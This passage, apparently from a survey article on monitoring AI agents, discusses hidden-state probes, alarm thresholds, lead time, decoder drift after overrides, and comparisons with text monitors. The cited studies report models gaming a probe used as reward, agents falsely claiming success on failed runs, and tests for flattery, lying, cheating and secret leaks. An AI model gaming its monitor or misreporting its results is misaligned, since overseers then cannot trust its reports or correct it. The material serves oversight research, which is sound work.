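An overseer can combine the scores from many steps instead of reacting to a single high one. Suppose the score is high at half of the steps in a dangerous episode and at 5 per cent of the steps in a safe one. The overseer starts with 1, multiplies it by 10 (0.5/0.05) after each high score and by about 0.53 (0.5/0.95) after each low one, and raises the alarm when the product reaches 1,000. If the readings are independent, the chance that a safe episode ever triggers the alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the episode lasts. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for controllers that come with a learned safety condition. If the condition holds, the probability of an alarm at any point in the episode stays below a chosen limit.

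Waiting for the total to reach 1,000 delays the alarm. In a dangerous episode, this takes about nine steps on average, while the first high score comes after two. The delay grows if the danger starts late. After 20 safe steps, the total has typically fallen to about 1/20,000, so the alarm takes roughly 12 steps longer. We could avoid this extra delay by not letting the total fall below 1, but then the guarantee for the whole episode would no longer hold.

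Hidden states at neighbouring steps are very similar, so the decoder may make the same mistake several times in a row. Three high scores at the start of an episode are enough to trigger the alarm, even if all three come from the same mistake. A realistic threshold therefore has to be based on complete recorded episodes, which include these runs of errors.

When an overseer monitors several signals, averaging them can hide a change in only one. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) therefore keeps separate running totals for the agent's text, its uncertainty and its actions, and bases the alarm on the largest total. It sets the threshold using only healthy episodes, so this step requires no examples of failure.

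### Does the alarm come early enough?

An alarm's lead time is the time between the alarm and the last moment the overseer can prevent the harm. In the key task, an alarm that sounds as the agent lifts the green lid may be correct but come too late for the overseer to act.

*RESCUE* (2026) tested whether stopping a robot at the alarm would still have helped. For one robot policy, an alarm at a random time came too late in about 73 per cent of the failures that an earlier stop could have prevented. In one test environment, a trained failure detector's alarms were no better timed than random ones. That type of detector ranked failures above successes well, but it raised false alarms in 26.5 per cent of successful runs, although its threshold was meant to keep that rate at 5 per cent.

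Raghav tested the same kind of probe on leaks at different distances. The table gives the AUROC, calculated by comparing each output only with others from the same scenario and round.

| Question for the probe | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this output leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next output leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will the agent leak it in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
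| Will the agent ever leak it? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Such a probe could block an output but could rarely give a person time to step in. It also flagged permitted disclosures, so it seems to detect that the agent is about to reveal the value, whether or not the disclosure is permitted.

An overseer can get earlier warning from an agent that plans. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained networks to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that simulates possible moves before it acts, accuracy rose from 40 to 87 per cent when the predictor received the agent's plan as well as the current state and action. For two agents without an explicit plan, a DRC agent and the simpler IMPALA, access to hidden activations helped only moderately.

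Chung and colleagues also marked a random empty square and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five steps. The hidden activations of the DRC and IMPALA agents did not help these predictions, probably because the square had no effect on reward and the agents had no reason to represent it. A readout could fail to predict a particular danger for the same reason. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a DRC agent that did give early warning of box moves, but where the boxes go affects reward.

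The alternative is to run a copy of the agent in a learned simulation of its environment and give the predictor the simulated moves. Chung and colleagues found that this worked very well for the DRC and IMPALA agents, better than reading the plans of the planning agents. But it depends on a good simulation. When they made the simulation less accurate, predictions from internal states generally held up better, at least for actions.

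A readout that rises just before an action may also reflect that action rather than a decision about the outcome. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two in language models that wrote out their reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers. In cases where the model eventually gave the right answer, they took its internal state just before it first named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer.

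For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent by chance. When the model was about to write its conclusion, the final answer was decodable 18.2 per cent of the time 16 tokens before its name appeared, and 85.7 per cent one token before. The next name is not always easier to decode than the final answer, because the opposite was true with a different model, task and type of probe.

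We could run the same test on the agent in the key task, using trials where it has to walk past the blue box to reach the green one. We would train one decoder to predict the next box the agent passes and another to predict the box it opens. The second decoder is useful as an early warning only if it outputs "green" while the agent is still approaching the blue box.

### Ageing

A decoder learns from the hidden states the agent visited during data collection. It can become less accurate if the environment changes, the agent receives more training, or the overseer's interventions put the agent in unfamiliar situations.

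*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot failure monitor that keeps learning after deployment to adapt to changing conditions. In simulation, its false-alarm rate stayed between 8.2 and 8.9 per cent across test suites, while an existing monitor with a fixed threshold ranged from 8.2 to 23.2 per cent. When several conditions changed together, the learning monitor's rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent. Continued learning also needs reliable records of what went wrong, because the monitor may learn to treat a harmful episode as normal if nobody notices it.

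Interventions are a special problem because the alarm itself can cause them. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied a simulated drone that has to reach a destination while avoiding ten moving aircraft. The drone receives delayed and incomplete information about the three nearest aircraft, so it needs a memory, which is provided by an LSTM with a hidden state of 64 numbers. During an override, something else steers the drone while the LSTM keeps updating. Scripted supervisors carried out most of the overrides, and a human operator did the rest in a smaller test.

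To measure what the hidden state still held, Conrad and colleagues trained linear probes for quantities such as the drone's position and its distance from the nearest aircraft. They scaled each quantity to have a variance of 1 and defined its decodability as

D = 1 − RMSE²

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the probe. D is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Without an override, it was 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft and 0.91 for the drone's next action.

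A probe may do worse after an override because the information has gone or because the agent now encodes it differently. Suppose a hidden state normally contains +1 when the key is in the red box and −1 when it is in the blue one, with both equally likely. If the override reverses the signs, the old probe is always wrong by 2, so its D is 1 − 4 = −3. A new probe trained on the overridden states learns the reversed code and gets a D of 1. But if the override sets the number to 0 in every episode, even a new probe can only guess the average, and its D is 0.

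The within-arm gap distinguishes reversed signs from lost information. Conrad and colleagues ran each simulation with and without the override, using the same starting point and random seed. They trained a separate probe for each version and took the difference between their scores. In the example, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0 when the signs are reversed and 1 − 0 = 1 when the information is gone. They also calculated a corrected gap, which keeps the original probe but subtracts the extra error from using it on states it was not trained for.

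Between 15 and 60 steps after the override, the corrected gaps were mostly positive, and they were largest and most consistent for the drone's next action and for past events. New observations could partly restore the drone's information about the current situation, but not about the past. Because the probes are linear, some information that seems lost may still be present in a form they cannot decode.

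Drones with larger gaps more often failed after an override when they would have succeeded without one. The rate rose from 39 per cent in the quarter of episodes with the smallest corrected gaps to 54 per cent in the quarter with the largest. The researchers also transplanted the LSTM's state from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the drone's physical position unchanged. This raised the later collision rate by 4.6 per cent, so the altered memory did some harm by itself.

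Resetting the memory after the override made collisions more frequent, because it also erased useful information. Telling the network when someone else was steering, and training it with such interruptions, worked better. With scheduled overrides, this cut the rate of later collisions from 0.15 to between 0.04 and 0.06. In the human test, with 40 episodes for each design, failures caused by the override fell from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent. The test had only one operator, and the simulation is two-dimensional, so the exact rates may not apply to real drones.

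Readouts may therefore be less accurate after an overseer responds to an alarm by pausing or steering the agent. The decoder's training data should include states from after such interventions.

Further training does not always make a decoder much worse. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small language model learned to solve arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning. A probe trained before the reinforcement learning still predicted afterwards whether the model's answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a probe trained afterwards. The reward came from a program that checked the answers, not from the probe.

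### When the readout becomes a reward

Training an agent against its monitor can make the monitor unreliable, because the agent may learn to change the readout without changing the behaviour the overseer cares about.

Yeung and Ramaswamy, in a student project at Stanford, showed how quickly this can happen. They used a probe's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the only reward for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Over 100 training steps, the average estimate rose from 0.45 to 0.99, but the share of correct answers fell from 0.57 to 0.32. For about the first 30 steps, accuracy changed little and the probe's estimates stayed close to it, so a trial that short would not have revealed the problem.

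The probe was trained on solutions in which correct answers tended to come with orderly, step-by-step writing. A second run started from an earlier version of the model, which learned to write this way every time, even when its arithmetic was wrong. Every answer in that run had at least three of the seven stylistic features the researchers counted, compared with 15 per cent of answers from a model trained with the answer checker.

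The same probe was useful when it did not influence training. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. Multiplying the probe's estimate by the checker's score also prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could receive a reward of at most 0.1. But an overseer usually has no checker for the dangers a probe is supposed to find. The researchers tested the probe as a reward only on this model, which has about half a billion parameters.

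### Comparing readouts with other signals

An agent's hidden state results from what it has observed and done. A monitor with a complete record of that history and unlimited computing power could, in principle, predict the agent's behaviour at least as well as one that reads the hidden state. Gao proves this for the activations of a language model, which are a fixed function of its input. A decoder's advantages are practical, since it may need less data or computing power and can help when the overseer's record leaves out something the agent saw.

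Raghav's results show why a probe should be compared with a text monitor trained on the same labelled examples. An existing language-model monitor that read only the text caught 26 per cent of the leaks, while the probe caught 82 per cent at a similar rate of false flags. But a simple word-count classifier trained on the same examples as the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, against the probe's 0.98. Most of the probe's advantage over the existing monitor therefore came from training on labelled leaks.

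*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for the hidden state. A probe predicted when a language-model agent needed information that was no longer in its working context with an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.549 for a classifier that used only simple facts such as the length of the conversation. However, the labels were another language model's judgements, and that classifier is a weaker baseline than one that reads the text.

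Monitoring behaviour alone can also give warning well before a failure. *CURA* (2026) monitors computer-using agents without access to their activations. It detected 42.3 per cent of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end of the run, with false alarms in 6.6 per cent of successful runs. The agents' own reports were much less useful, because the agents claimed success at the end of 64 of 71 failed runs. Behavioural monitors face the same trade-off as decoders between false alarms and missed failures. On one set of programming tasks, the monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) raised no false alarms at its strictest setting but caught only 11.3 per cent of failures.

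Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer another source of information. A July 2026 test compared such reasoning with readouts from natural language autoencoders, using models that monitored coding agents for cheating. A classifier trained on readouts of the monitors' activations often found cheating that the monitors' yes-or-no verdicts had missed. A classifier trained on the monitors' written reasoning found more, though the readouts revealed a few cases that the reasoning did not. Probes did best overall. The activations came from the monitors, not the agents, so the test does not show which method would reveal more about an agent's intentions. A recurrent agent that only plays games writes no reasoning, so this comparison cannot be made for it.

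Another option is to train the agent's own model to answer questions about its behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an observer to Qwen3.6-27B as a separate role, alongside the assistant that talks to users. The observer shares the assistant's network and learns from questions whose answers the researchers could check against what the assistant did. The table gives the average AUROC on five tests, including tests for flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks.

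| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer in a separate role | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to report on itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Another model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Assistant questioned directly | 0.776 |

Two other, larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's network helps. The observer lost its advantage when it had to reason and state a probability, scoring 0.823 against an outside model's 0.822. The tests did not compare the observer with a monitor that reads the assistant's written reasoning. Because the assistant and observer share a network, bad behavior the assistant learns might also spread to the observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

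Combining monitors can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each have the 90 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-alarm rate from the first example, and their errors are independent. If the overseer acts only when both raise an alarm, the overseer catches 81 of the 100 dangerous episodes and responds to about 10 false alarms, so 89 per cent of the alarms acted on are real. If the overseer acts when either monitor raises an alarm, the overseer catches 99 dangerous episodes, but only about 5 per cent of the alarms are real.

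When Raghav required both the probe and a text monitor to flag an output, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10 at the same limit on false alarms. Both monitors received the same input, and at such strict thresholds the text monitor missed most leaks. Raghav suggests sending flagged outputs to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a program that checks the drafted reply before the agent sends it. *CURA* similarly uses its alarm to decide when to call a stronger, more expensive model. It called that model on 38 runs, and 23 of the 70 runs that would otherwise have failed succeeded.
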